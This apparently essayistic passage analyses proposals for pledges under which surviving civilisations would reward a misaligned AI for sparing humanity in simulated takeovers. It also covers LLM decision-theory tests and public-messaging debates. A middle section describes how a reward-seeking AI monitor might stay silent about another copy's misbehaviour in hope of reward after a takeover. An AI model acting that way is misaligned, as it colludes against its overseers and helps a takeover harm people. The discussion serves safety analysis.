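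Suppose an AI thinks only one world exists, with a 1 per cent chance that humanity succeeded in it and is running 1,000 simulated takeovers. If humanity failed, the only takeover is real. A thirder AI puts its chance of being simulated at about 91 per cent, while a halfer puts it at 1 per cent. A halfer that follows causal decision theory refuses an offer of 10 planets. The disagreement matters less if the AI thinks that worlds of both kinds exist, as Matolcsi's argument usually assumes.

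*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) describes an informal test of seven leading models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven gave the thirder answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem and took only one box in Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, the largest group, about 39 per cent, took both boxes. When asked what they would do if the $1 million prize were only $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both.

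The author suggests that a model that switches its answer was never reasoning from principle. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box yields $990.99 on average and taking both yields $1,010.01, so even someone who treats their choice as evidence about the prediction should take both. Grok made nearly the same calculation and still took one box, which looks more like repeating a familiar answer than good decision theory.

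Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, wrote most of the questions in a much larger test called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the 537 questions have objectively correct answers, and guessing gets about 40 per cent of those right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers were also more likely to take one box. If that continues, a very capable AI may be open to the version of the deal that needs no simulations. But nobody can check reasoning about distant payers by experiment or proof, and an article on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which presents an index that includes DTBench, warns that models are typically worse at tasks that can't be checked in those ways.

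*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measured how similar two models were by how often they gave the same answers to Newcomb-type questions. Two models answering at random would agree about 34 per cent of the time. Telling a model how similar it is to its partner can lead it to cooperate, which suggests that models can consider links between their own choices and someone else's. However, the partner was another player in the same game, not a civilisation that the model could only imagine.

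### How training changes a model's decision theory

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) shows that training can easily move a model in the other direction. The researchers had Kimi K2.6 play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself, in scenarios such as two market stalls choosing whether to hold or slash their prices. If both players cooperate, each gets one point, and if both defect, neither gets any. If only one defects, the defector gets two points and the cooperator loses one.

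They sampled 16 attempts at a time, scored each one against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator averages about −0.07 points and a defector about 1.07, while the group averages 0.5. Training therefore favours defection, even though each attempt gets one point if all cooperate and nothing if all defect.

After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from evidential decision theory, which treats one's choice as evidence about what others will do, to causal decision theory, and only two moved the other way. Kimi said that cooperating with a copy of itself was irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6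 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 attempts.

The researchers think commercial training is very unlikely to copy this set-up, though other training in which several AIs interact could have a weaker version of this effect. Their result supports Matolcsi's decision to keep the simulations in his proposal for AIs that follow causal decision theory. But all of this evidence comes from stated opinions or small games, and an AI that discusses Newcomb's problem well might still not give up anything it values in a distant bargain.

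### Who else could sway it?

Lao Mein feared that an AI open to offers from hypothetical simulators would be easy to exploit. This objection is more serious the more each would-be simulator asks for. Sparing people for a year might use up one part in 100 million of the resources the AI could reach. If it accepted a million offers of that size, it would lose about 1 per cent of those resources, even if it got nothing in return. A stranger who claims to be a simulator and demands the AI's data centres is asking for much more, because without them the AI may never take over.

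The stranger can also promise more. If he offers 10^30 planets and the AI gives his story a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, it expects to gain 10^21 planets, as many as it could reach in the earlier example. To avoid this trap, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, the AI's trust in an offer has to fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows. The survivors' offer should fare better than most, because they promise only a few of the many planets they would really own.

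The objection is more serious for an AI that only wants reward. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen compares such an AI to a hungry dog that obeys its trainer only while that is the best way to get food. If its developers can reliably give it reward, it may never attempt a takeover, in which case the simulation deal is unnecessary. If a more ambitious AI provides the reward instead, that AI may end up in control, and the survivors will have to bargain with it.

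Openness to distant rewards could even help cause a takeover. Suppose developers use one copy of an AI to monitor another. A monitor that wants reward would normally report any misbehaviour it sees. But if it expects the other copy to win and then reward everyone who helped, it has a reason to stay quiet. Mallen thinks it plausible, though quite uncertain, that this could happen without any contact between the monitor and whoever eventually pays it. Whoever ends up in power could reward past help very cheaply, or use simulations of the kind Bostrom described. In February 2026 he had already published a whole essay on the question, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

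So making AIs more open to these promises could do more harm than good. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of takeover and a 50 per cent chance that a takeover kills everyone, which makes the total risk of everyone being killed 15 per cent. If greater openness cut the chance that a takeover kills everyone to 45 per cent but raised the chance of takeover above a third, the total risk would rise. Matolcsi doesn't propose training AIs to listen to simulators, and Mallen's worry is a good reason not to do so.

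### Before the AI can predict distant payers

Even an AI with suitable goals might have to decide too early. Greenblatt's version of the deal depends on the AI predicting the survivors, which may be hardest when the AI would lose the most by sparing people.

The AI doesn't have to be a very good predictor, though. Suppose a young AI guesses correctly 55 per cent of the time whether the survivors would hand over the planets, and spares people when it guesses that they would. People are then spared in 55 per cent of cases if the survivors are willing, compared with 45 per cent if they aren't. Being willing raises the chance of being spared by 10 percentage points, but the survivors have to hand over planets in 55 per cent of cases. If success and failure are equally common, it makes sense for them to offer up to 10/55, or about 18 per cent, of what Earth is worth to them. Matolcsi says he would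 give up a galaxy for Earth, and 18 per cent of a galaxy is far more than 10 planets. If the AI guesses no better than chance, they should offer nothing.

The AI could also wait, since it can always kill people later. Suppose it sees a 1 per cent chance that it will eventually find a deal worth a millionth of a universe. That chance is worth one part in 100 million of a universe, just enough to make up for losing the same amount to a year's delay. This reasoning works best once the AI is secure, because it may not be able to wait a year during the takeover.

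With simulations, the AI only has to guess what its testers would reward. The o3 snapshots made similar guesses about their grader, but Højmark and colleagues note that current models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. Further training usually reduces such mistakes. An AI that had just taken over would not be corrected this way, and would have to guess mostly from what people wrote before they lost control.

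## Does a public pledge made today add anything?

People who want a future AI to know what its testers would reward can publish a pledge to reward mercy. The argument for doing so now treats the pledge as cheap insurance and has four premises:

1. A pledge costs almost nothing to make.
2. An AI that takes over may read it.
3. It is evidence of what surviving civilisations do.
4. Even a small rise in the chance that an AI spares people is worth a great deal.

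Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of takeover, and one pledge raises the chance that the AI then spares everyone by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, a pledge that takes an afternoon to write would save 2,400 lives in expectation (0.3 × 0.000001 × 8 billion). If the other premises hold, the fourth premise is hard to dispute. But the one-in-a-million figure is invented, and a pledge might also do harm, so this calculation is not enough to support the argument.

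The first premise is nearly true if we count only the resources a pledge uses today. The larger downsides come later, if survivors have to honour the pledge or if someone exploits them through it.

### What would an AI learn from a pledge?

The second premise is probably the safest. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and an AI that had taken over could look up whatever it hadn't learned in training. But an AI that finds *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* will also find the comments, where several people doubt that anyone will keep the promise and Matolcsi worries that he might not want to keep it.

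The third premise is less obvious. If an AI has really taken over, the people who made the pledge will never fulfill it. Their pledge matters only as evidence of what similar people do in worlds where humanity won. Matolcsi thinks his own willingness to honor the pledge is evidence that the winners would generally be willing too, so in a sense "our" decision helps to save us.

Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. The child and the fireman may reason a little alike, but almost none of the credit belongs to the child. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for survivors whose history split from ours long ago, but not for survivors who are genetic copies of people alive today, because their decisions should be fairly strongly correlated with ours.

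The fireman analogy shows that people who make a pledge today don't deserve credit for a rescue that others would carry out. But an AI's choice depends on whether people of this kind pay, not on who deserves credit. A pledge is some evidence about the values that the people making it share with those who would have to pay. The evidence is weak, because a pledge is easy to make for people who will never have to keep it themselves.

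Weak evidence can change a decision only if the decision was already close. The commenter avturchin suggested that a young AI with no idea whether survivors would keep their word might put the chance at 50 per cent and accept the deal anyway. Let w be the probability that the survivors keep their word, if the AI is in one of their tests. With a reward of 10 planets, a causal reasoner spares Earth when 10qw > 1 − q. If w is 1, q must be above 9 per cent, as before. If w is 50 per cent, q must be above about 17 per cent, so the deal can still work when the AI seriously doubts that it will get the reward.

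Suppose a pledge raises w from 50 to 60 per cent, which would be a remarkable effect for one essay. The threshold for q then falls from about 17 per cent to about 14. The pledge saves people only if the AI's estimate of q lies between those two figures, because an AI with a higher estimate, such as 30 per cent, would have spared them anyway, and one with a lower estimate, such as 5 per cent, would kill them despite the pledge.

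### Shlegeris, Dai and the comic books

Shlegeris, who would promise only to think the argument over later, gave no example of what made acausal trade frightening, but examples are easy to construct. Suppose survivors have bound themselves to give whatever it takes to save people elsewhere. An AI that would have spared its humans for two planets now has a reason to hold out for a galaxy. Or suppose they have bound themselves to give 10 planets for each human population that an AI leaves alive, and keeping a population alive takes up one planet. An AI with no humans could create some, threaten to kill them, and gain a net nine planets for each population it then spared. Survivors could refuse to trade for hostages only if they were still free to change their minds. An AI that predicted their refusal would have no reason to take hostages.

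This is a problem for Matolcsi's pledge. He has written publicly that he would give up a galaxy to keep Earth, and a bargaining AI would learn far more from that than from his opening offer of 10 planets.

Dai doubted that people could bind their later selves at all. Dai also thought the argument for the deal was much weaker without a commitment, whether people couldn't make one or just didn't, because nobody would know what survivors would decide.

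A promise to think wasn't enough for Matolcsi. He is now afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a small part of the universe to prevent it seems an obviously good deal. A million years after a safe outcome, he would no longer be afraid, and 10 planets might seem a lot to give up to save one in another world. He worried that if he promised only to think carefully, his future self would decide he was a total utilitarian, someone who wants to maximize the sum of everyone's well-being, and keep the planets. He described his commitment as "just my current self yelling at my future self" to rescue people anyway, and he expected to keep his word.

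Dai didn't see why the future self should honor the pledge, since an adult wouldn't keep a childhood vow to spend a fortune on comic books. Another commenter, Ben Pace, said he had known some adults to make such commitments to themselves, though he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

Matolcsi conceded that he couldn't make a binding commitment, but he thought the comparison to a child's vow supported his case. A child who solemnly vowed to spend one part in 100 million of his future wealth on action figures would usually keep the vow if he became rich. A hundred-millionth of a billion dollars is ten dollars, and most people would spend that much to please the child they used to be.

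Dai replied that we might keep such a vow because we are unsure whether we owe something to our former selves, but that people in the far future probably wouldn't share that doubt. He also thought they would value wealth differently. Each extra dollar matters less to a person today than the last, so a billionaire doesn't miss $10. A future utilitarian who turns resources directly into good lives may value the last star as much as the first. If 10^21 stars are within reach, one part in 100 million is 10 trillion stars, and the sentimental value of an old promise may look very small compared with what those stars could support.

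The second reply is stronger, but it applies only to survivors who value resources in this way. Dai is right that a pledge doesn't bind anyone who doesn't already care about keeping it. Many people do care about keeping promises, though, and some of them may survive.

After reading the responses, Matolcsi agreed with Shlegeris that nobody should promise specific actions until people understand how to handle blackmail, and he replaced his original pledge with a narrower one. It applies only if humanity wins, he is alive to see it, there is no reason against the scheme that people don't know about today, and the scheme's only downside is leaving a small fraction of the conquered universe unused. In that case, he promises to remember how frightening it was to live before anyone knew the outcome, to argue for running something like the simulations, and, if necessary, to spend a significant fraction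 of his own resources on them. He asked others who worry about AI killing everyone, and who aren't strict utilitarians, to make a similarly vague promise.

These conditions protect him against most of the hostage cases, since they let him withdraw if an AI creates people in order to threaten them. They also make the pledge less informative, because an AI reading it would know that a survivor who wants to keep his planets can usually think of a new reason to do so.

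### Would survivors still want to pay?

If only planets count, the deal is always bad for people. An AI that values all planets equally accepts only if it ends up with more of them, weighted by measure, and people lose every planet it gains. Both sides can benefit only if people value keeping Earth's population alive more than whatever else they could do with the planets they give up.

Soares expected survivors to have better uses for the resources. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, partly because two people can have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms. If he is right, moving resources from a world where humanity won to one where it lost is wasteful even if all of them arrive.

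Matolcsi found this objection baffling. Many people already think it obvious that saving Earth in the worlds where we lose is worth giving up a few planets in the worlds where we win, and they could give up the planets from their own share without asking the utilitarians. The objection works only if everyone in the future comes to share the same values, or if those who disagree aren't allowed to act on their own. He said such a future didn't sound very glorious to him. He also thought that people who warn parents that AI will kill their children should admit it if they would refuse to use a billionth of humanity's future resources to prevent that.

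A small minority of surviving civilisations honouring the deal would be enough. If only a fraction w do, they must offer 1/w times as much to make up for the rest. If one in 100 does, the offer has to be 100 times larger, which is still a tiny share of a universe if success is common and the AI accepts only a year's delay.

But his own views show how the minority could shrink. One commenter argued that his values were inconsistent. If he wanted at least one Earth society to continue, one would in some worlds anyway, and if he cared about the number of such societies, he should want to create new ones instead of rescuing this one. Matolcsi replied that the commenter was probably right, and that arguments like this had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism over the past year. He compared his mind to a parliament in which the factions that simply don't want their friends to die still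 hold far more than one seat in 100 million. That is easily enough to support giving up so little, but his views had changed noticeably in a year, and the pledge might have to last for millions of years.

Survivors who do care about the dead may also prefer another way of helping them. TsviBT suggested that they could simulate many possible worlds, find people who were about to die, and bring them into the survivors' own world. Habryka wondered whether he would rather recreate Earth as a kind of reserve than bargain for its survival elsewhere. Neither plan would require giving an AI anything in return. Neither would help people who want to go on living on the Earth they know, but survivors who thought a copy was just as good would have no reason to keep the original bargain.

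### How societies have rewarded past conduct

People have often had to decide whether to reward someone they no longer needed. Pessimists can point to heroes who received statues instead of money, but some of the usual examples are weaker than they look. Thomas Jefferson died deep in debt, but two state legislatures then each gave his daughter $10,000. Marie Curie is also cited, but in 1923 France granted her a pension that her daughters could inherit.

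The treatment of soldiers is closer to the present question, because a government in danger makes them promises that it has to keep after the danger has passed. In 1780, during the American Revolutionary War, Congress promised half pay for life to officers who served until the end. After the war was won, it replaced the pension with five years' full pay in certificates, which soon lost most of their value. In 1828, Congress granted full pay for life to those who were still alive.

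Other wartime promises fared worse. In January 1865, General Sherman set aside land along the southern coast of the United States for freed families, in plots of up to 40 acres. Before the end of the year, President Andrew Johnson had ordered most of it returned to its former owners.

Britain's treatment of Admiral Nelson shows how selective gratitude can be. On the morning of the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson wrote a request that his country provide for Emma Hamilton, the woman he loved. He died that day in a victory that his countrymen believed had saved Britain from invasion. Parliament gave his brother's family £5,000 a year until an Act of 1947 provided for the payments to end. Hamilton got nothing from the government and died poor in Calais.

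The most encouraging precedent is that people who showed mercy when they had power over others' lives were later rewarded. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has honoured more than 28,000 non-Jews who risked their lives to save Jews. Since 1986 a foundation in New York has sent monthly payments to elderly rescuers in need. Oskar Schindler, whose businesses failed after the war, lived partly on money from Jews he had saved. No one had promised the rescuers anything, which suggests that survivors may pay out of gratitude without an earlier pledge.

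Societies have also spent far larger shares of their wealth because of past events than the deal would need. In 1988 the United States agreed to pay $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American it had interned during the Second World War. The payments totaled about $1.6 billion, or one part in 3,000 of US output in 1988. But they compensated people for an injustice, and the victims had campaigned for them for years.

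In nearly all these cases, the people with a claim existed, and they or others could ask for the money. Survivors could break this pledge by never running the simulation, and then the AI would not exist to complain. They may also feel much less grateful to an AI for sparing people they had placed in its power than to a man who had saved their grandmother. The historical record makes it plausible that somebody would keep the pledge, but it gives little reason to expect a whole civilisation to do so without pressure.

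### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

A homeowner has to buy fire insurance before a fire, because no insurer will sell it afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Some bargains benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so they have to be made before the outcome is known.

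Its main example is a race between the United States and China. Each has 10 units of resources and a 50 per cent chance of winning a decisive advantage. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Suppose each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it owns, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on that scale. Splitting the winnings would give each side 5,000, so both should agree to it. But a side that becomes more than about 92 per cent sure of winning will prefer to gamble, and one that has already won has no selfish reason to share.

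People today are in a similar position to the two countries before the race, because they don't know whether humanity will succeed. Someone who cares much more about staying alive than about owning a slightly larger share of the universe would give up a little of that share if humanity succeeds in exchange for a better chance of living if it fails. A survivor looking back on the same deal would see only what they had to give up.

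Forethought considers enforcement a serious problem even between people and states that can meet, watch each other and retaliate. Courts in common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Forethought's more hopeful suggestions include AI systems built to enforce an agreement even against the interests of whoever built them. A simulation-based deal could use such a system on the human side, but that would be a binding commitment, with the exposure to blackmail that Shlegeris wants to avoid. A pledge offers none of this enforcement, and the AI that depends on it is in another world and can't go to court.

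The same analysis suggests how to write a better pledge. Forethought would limit how much of their future resources people can sign away. It would also let a later, wiser judge cancel agreements that were badly reasoned when made, but not those people regret only because they lost the bet. Matolcsi's narrowed promise already limits the payment to a small fraction and allows cancellation in light of new knowledge. It would be clearer if it also said that humanity's success does not count as such knowledge, because the payment, like an insurance premium, is owed even if the disaster never happens.

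Greenblatt doubted that advance commitments matter much, except under fairly narrow assumptions. He thought a person gains from making one only if they care much less about other universes than about this one and follow evidential decision theory. Someone who cares about other universes as much as this one can simply decide to pay after surviving. Under evidential decision theory, making a promise is evidence that others will make one too. A causal reasoner doesn't expect a promise made here to influence aliens or other branches, while an updateless reasoner will pay later without having promised anything. Greenblatt guessed that people should be roughly updateless and commit only to following whatever version of decision theory turns out to be right.

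Soares made the same point about the traveller at the ATM. He would pay the driver even though he had never committed to paying, because when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He thinks there are probably competent civilisations that will look carefully for the places where their history could have gone wrong, and then pay for rescues in other branches for the same reason.

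Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, reasoned differently. He said that he cares only about the real world and that, standing at the ATM, he would be better off keeping the money, although his earlier self would have wanted to force him to pay. Dai found it puzzling that a person should want to overrule a later self who knows more about which world is real. But Dai no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory, and said that if his future self followed something like it, that would be because it seemed right to him then.

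So a pledge adds little with the two kinds of survivor that decision theorists mostly discuss. Updateless survivors would honor the deal without it, and survivors like DiGiovanni would need something stronger to make them do so. A pledge could still influence people who have no settled theory but feel that they should keep their word. People of roughly this kind paid the officers of 1780, 48 years late.

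### If the AI could work out the policy anyway

A mature superintelligence would hardly need anyone's pledge. It could study everything people have written and done, estimate how many would honor a deal after narrowly escaping disaster, and correct for the tendency of frightened people to make generous promises. Matolcsi himself calls his proposal a natural one that many others have suggested in various forms, so he can't consistently believe that an AI would never have thought of it without him.

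A commenter called gb argued that in some worlds even the policy would hardly matter. If humanity had been very likely to solve alignment, an AI that found itself in charge would already suspect it was in a simulation, because that would explain why such capable people had apparently failed. Survivors could ask their aligned AI how lucky they had been, and run the tests mainly if they had been very lucky. On this view, pledges are most useful in worlds where success was unlikely, but survivors in those worlds are also least able to fulfil them.

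A public pledge is more useful to a young AI, which may have little time, predict poorly, and not think of human simulators unless somebody mentions them. Greenblatt saw little need for commitments, but still thought it would be good to make clear what the payment policy might be, so that AIs could predict it more easily and would know that avoiding killing people was probably a good idea. The details may matter more than the promise here, because an AI could guess that survivors would reward kindness without guessing that they would accept uploads but pay less for them, or that it would lose the reward if it tested for a simulation first.

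Most of that information is already public, however. Nelson published a promise in 2007 and Matolcsi published a much fuller one in 2024, so another person repeating them would add very little. An AI would learn more from a statement by a government or a leading AI company, since such organisations are more likely to control large resources if things go well. Such a statement would also attract more attention from would-be blackmailers.

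A short pledge that includes Matolcsi's conditions is still worth writing for an individual who really would want to honor a deal, because it takes almost no effort and leaves the writer free to refuse a blackmailer. A stronger commitment would give up that freedom to reassure an AI that can probably predict what the survivors will do anyway, or one too early in its development to tell a binding promise from an ordinary one.

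## Could hope in such deals make people less careful?

Matolcsi wrote his pledge for a future AI, but people are reading it first. If some of them conclude that an AI would probably spare them, they may put less effort into preventing AI takeover. Such a pledge takes only an afternoon to write, but it could then lead to deaths by making takeover more likely.

### How hope could mislead

In his 2022 essay, Soares worried that people who devise these schemes could easily lose track of which step in a long chain of bargains and simulations the result mainly depends on. Every extra step is another chance to be too optimistic, and after a takeover there may be nobody able to correct the mistake. He suggests that anyone who wants to talk about distant rescuers should talk about aliens who might buy stored copies of human minds from the AI. That hope also depends on strangers being kind and willing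 to pay, but the dependence is easy to see.

Matolcsi acknowledges that the hard step in his scheme is for somebody to solve alignment in the normal way, and he lists several ways the deal could fail. The title, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, is much less careful. Soares objected that it wasn't a fair summary, and many commenters took it literally. If regulars on a forum about AI misread him, someone who sees only the title could easily believe people have found a way to outwit the AI.

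Knight Lee, who writes on the same forum, worries that people who expect to survive a takeover may decide it matters more to stop China or some malicious group from getting advanced AI first. This concern was mostly about the popular belief that a misaligned AI would be slightly kind, and Knight Lee likes Matolcsi's trade. So a person can want someone to attempt the deal and still fear the effects of believing in it.

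Habryka thinks it is badly wrong to describe survival to people as "the AI will leave you alone", because the AI would take the world apart and rebuild it for its own purposes without giving people a say. Matolcsi's terms would prevent the worst of this on Earth, but humanity would still keep only one planet and could never renegotiate.

### Is a 50 per cent chance of death alarming enough?

Dai had a similar worry about an estimate by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that a misaligned AI has about a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. In a comment under another of Soares's essays, Christiano had argued that an AI might care very slightly, perhaps one part in a trillion, about the wishes of weaker beings, and that this could be enough for it to leave people alive. His estimate also allowed for fighting during the takeover and for AIs that want people dead. Christiano later said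 he considered bargains, including acausal trade, a more important reason than kindness for an AI to spare people, so the exchange also applies to simulation-based deals.

Dai feared that readers would take this to mean a 50 per cent chance of dying and a 50 per cent chance of living happily for a very long time. That might not sound so bad to people who would otherwise die of old age. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years without advanced AI, and 200 years if an AI takes over and spares her. If a takeover has a 95 per cent chance of killing her, she would live another 10 years on average. If the chance is 50 per cent, she would live another 100 on average. If she cares only about how long she lives, she would oppose a takeover at 95 per cent but support one at 50 per cent.

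Christiano replied that he objected to saying a misaligned AI would kill everyone because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming. He thought a 50 per cent chance was practically as alarming as a 95 per cent chance. Dai found this puzzling, since a 95 per cent chance seems almost twice as bad. Christiano then guessed that losing control of the future with a 50 per cent chance of dying is about 70 per cent as alarming as losing it with a 90 per cent chance. He thought such differences mattered very little compared with whether people believe a takeover could happen at all.

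Other commenters mostly supported him. One said he would take much the same precautions against a 30 per cent chance of his house flooding that week as against an 80 per cent chance. Another thought the lower figure might motivate people more, because at 90 per cent they may feel there is little they can do.

Who is right depends on what readers compare a takeover with. Suppose the chance of takeover is 30 per cent. If the chance that a takeover kills you falls from 95 to 50 per cent, your overall risk of being killed by one falls from 28.5 to 15 per cent. The average American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is about 1 per cent, so anyone who compares takeover with ordinary dangers still has a strong reason to prevent it.

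Dai thought readers who compare it with old age also need to hear that an AI might keep people alive in conditions they would hate, for instance because it enjoyed having power over them. Christiano didn't think misaligned AI was the main source of such risks, so he saw less need to mention them. Dai admitted that he might be worrying too much and suggested trying to find out what readers were concluding.

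### The honesty reply

Matolcsi asks people who put the probability that AI will kill literally everyone above 80 per cent to stop saying so or explain why his argument is wrong. An argument is no more likely to be wrong because it might reassure people. If experts leave it out to avoid reassuring people, they are asking the public to trust their estimate while hiding a reason to doubt it.

Greenblatt thinks anyone who refutes weak arguments should explain what the refutation doesn't cover, particularly if a stronger argument sounds similar. He also thinks they shouldn't imply that refuting a few bad arguments for a conclusion is strong evidence against it. In his view, Soares's 2022 essay broke both rules, as did other essays by Soares and Yudkowsky.

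One of his examples is Yudkowsky (2024), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which answers people who want faster AI development and say that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. The comparison shows that people don't give things away just because they can easily afford to. It doesn't cover the case where someone credibly offers Arnault $770 in return, which is closer to Matolcsi's proposal.

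Habryka defended Soares's choice of which arguments to rebut. He thought it was more important to debunk the bad arguments, because they were meant to change what people do now, while Matolcsi's argument didn't affect anyone's present decisions. Greenblatt replied that someone could use the same reasoning to ignore the good arguments against worrying about AI, since the bad ones are more likely to change what people do. Matolcsi added that about half of Soares's essay dealt with hopes that nobody could act on today either.

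Soares thought it would be misleading to tell people they won't really die because charitable aliens will run a simulation in which someone wakes up with their genes and childhood but a history that split from theirs years ago. That is a fair objection to calling such a rescue survival. But Matolcsi's deal is meant to keep the people on this Earth alive, and Greenblatt expects such bargains to change how a real AI treats real people.

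Matolcsi and Greenblatt are right that people who know the stronger argument should mention it or answer it, but the argument could still do harm. Greenblatt said that people with common-sense moral views should care less about AI takeover because of arguments like these. If he is right, a little reassurance is justified, but people might feel much more reassured than the argument warrants.

### How simple can the message be?

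Dai suggested that it might be reasonable to tell many audiences that a misaligned AI would kill everyone because it wouldn't care about them at all. He called this a possible "lie-to-children", a simplification like those used to teach physics in school. An accurate account would have to cover simulations, acausal trade, infinite universes and futures worse than death, which is far too much for most people. Christiano wasn't sure that people should ever tell adults such lies, and he was certain that they shouldn't keep defending them in an argument. Dai regretted using the phrase and said he hadn't meant to recommend lying.

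A simple message can also be true. Matolcsi endorses Christiano's statement that takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions and is a serious and irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake even without those deaths. When Greenblatt proposed something similar, Habryka objected that it was "completely the wrong magnitude". He said a few billion deaths would set the world's population back by a few decades, while a takeover would destroy humanity's whole future. Greenblatt then added that takeover would eliminate humanity's control over its future, and suggested comparing it to conquest by hostile aliens.

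Greenblatt's revised sentence is short, includes both dangers, and doesn't require the listener to have any opinion about simulations. Losing control of the future may not frighten people much, though. Greenblatt doubted that most people would think it extremely bad if an AI eventually left humans in charge of the solar system and took everything else. Habryka thought that "literally everyone you know dies" captured the situation much better. But Greenblatt wasn't sure this was even 50 per cent likely, and anyone who agrees with him can't honestly present it as what will happen.

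*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) urges people to say what they believe about the danger loudly, often and without embarrassment. By this standard, Soares can tell the public that everyone will die, because he expects it. A commenter who doesn't expect it replied that people could say just as confidently that AI is a real threat to humanity's existence and that society should do more about it. Uncertainty about simulations justifies leaving them out of a short warning, but not claiming more confidence than one has.

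### Do fallbacks weaken support for prevention?

Nobody seems to have measured whether arguments about simulation-based deals have changed anyone's priorities. Yudkowsky reports that people who favour faster AI development commonly say that Earth will be fine, but they may have adopted that argument because it suits them. Among those who debated Matolcsi's proposal, Matolcsi and Greenblatt still want to prevent takeover, and Habryka said it was unclear to him how such arguments could change what he should do now. This doesn't tell us much either, because all three had worried about takeover for years before the debate.

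The closest research is about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. Critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting carbon emissions. Economists call this kind of effect moral hazard. For example, a homeowner with fire insurance may be less careful about preventing fires.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this on 2,284 Americans without telling them the study was about climate. Everyone read short texts about abortion and gene editing, plus a third about either solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of limiting climate change, or racism. They earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could then keep the money or give it to a climate charity or another charity. They could also click a link to a real climate petition.

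| | Read about geoengineering | Read about limiting climate change | Read about racism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4 per cent | 14.3 per cent | 14.8 per cent |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3 per cent | 16.2 per cent | 15.8 per cent |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut their own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

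Reading about geoengineering had no statistically significant effect on any of these. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out a change of 5 percentage points or more in the share who gave to the climate charity, and of 0.21 points or more in support for a carbon tax, but not smaller effects. If 2 per cent of participants had decided not to give because of what they read, the charity would have lost about one donor in seven, and the study was too small to rule this out.

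A second experiment found signs of the opposite effect. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans for *Balanced messaging about solar geoengineering does not reduce average support for emissions reductions*. Participants read a balanced description of geoengineering, a message about the need to cut emissions, both, or neither. Average support for eight climate policies barely changed. Among people initially less concerned about global warming, reading about geoengineering seemed to raise support by about 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 55 per cent of it.

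People who read only about geoengineering also became more worried about global warming. Antoan and colleagues think the information may have made climate change seem like a harder problem with more at stake. Hearing about a fallback that sounds dangerous can make people more worried about the problem it is meant to address.

Larger and more realistic tests also found little sign of moral hazard. Merk and Wagner (2024) wrote Facebook posts for a large American environmental charity, with various messages about geoengineering and about removing carbon dioxide from the air, and tracked how users responded (Anthropocene Magazine, *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action*, 2024). The posts reached about 340,000 people and mostly did no better or worse than ordinary climate messages. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and framings. Cherry and colleagues (2022) had groups play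 a game in which they could invest in preventing climate damage. Players invested more in prevention, on average, when they also had the option of geoengineering.

The main exception is *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019), which found in an experiment that reading about geoengineering could reduce support for cutting emissions among both conservatives and others. According to Antoan and colleagues, this happened when the description was very optimistic and suggested that people wouldn't have to do much more about climate change, but not when it was more moderate.

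### How far does this carry over to AI?

The result from Raimi and colleagues is the most relevant here because it matches the difference between Matolcsi's title and his essay. The title's suggestion that an AI will spare people is like telling them they won't have to do much more about the climate. The essay lists ways the plan could fail and warns that billions may die anyway, so it is more like the balanced descriptions that had little effect.

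People who worry that reassurance makes others less careful may also overestimate this effect. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), one player in each group acted as a policymaker and decided about geoengineering for everyone. The other players didn't become less careful, but the policymakers tended to expect that they would. Experts who try to protect the public by keeping quiet about Matolcsi's argument could be making the same mistake.

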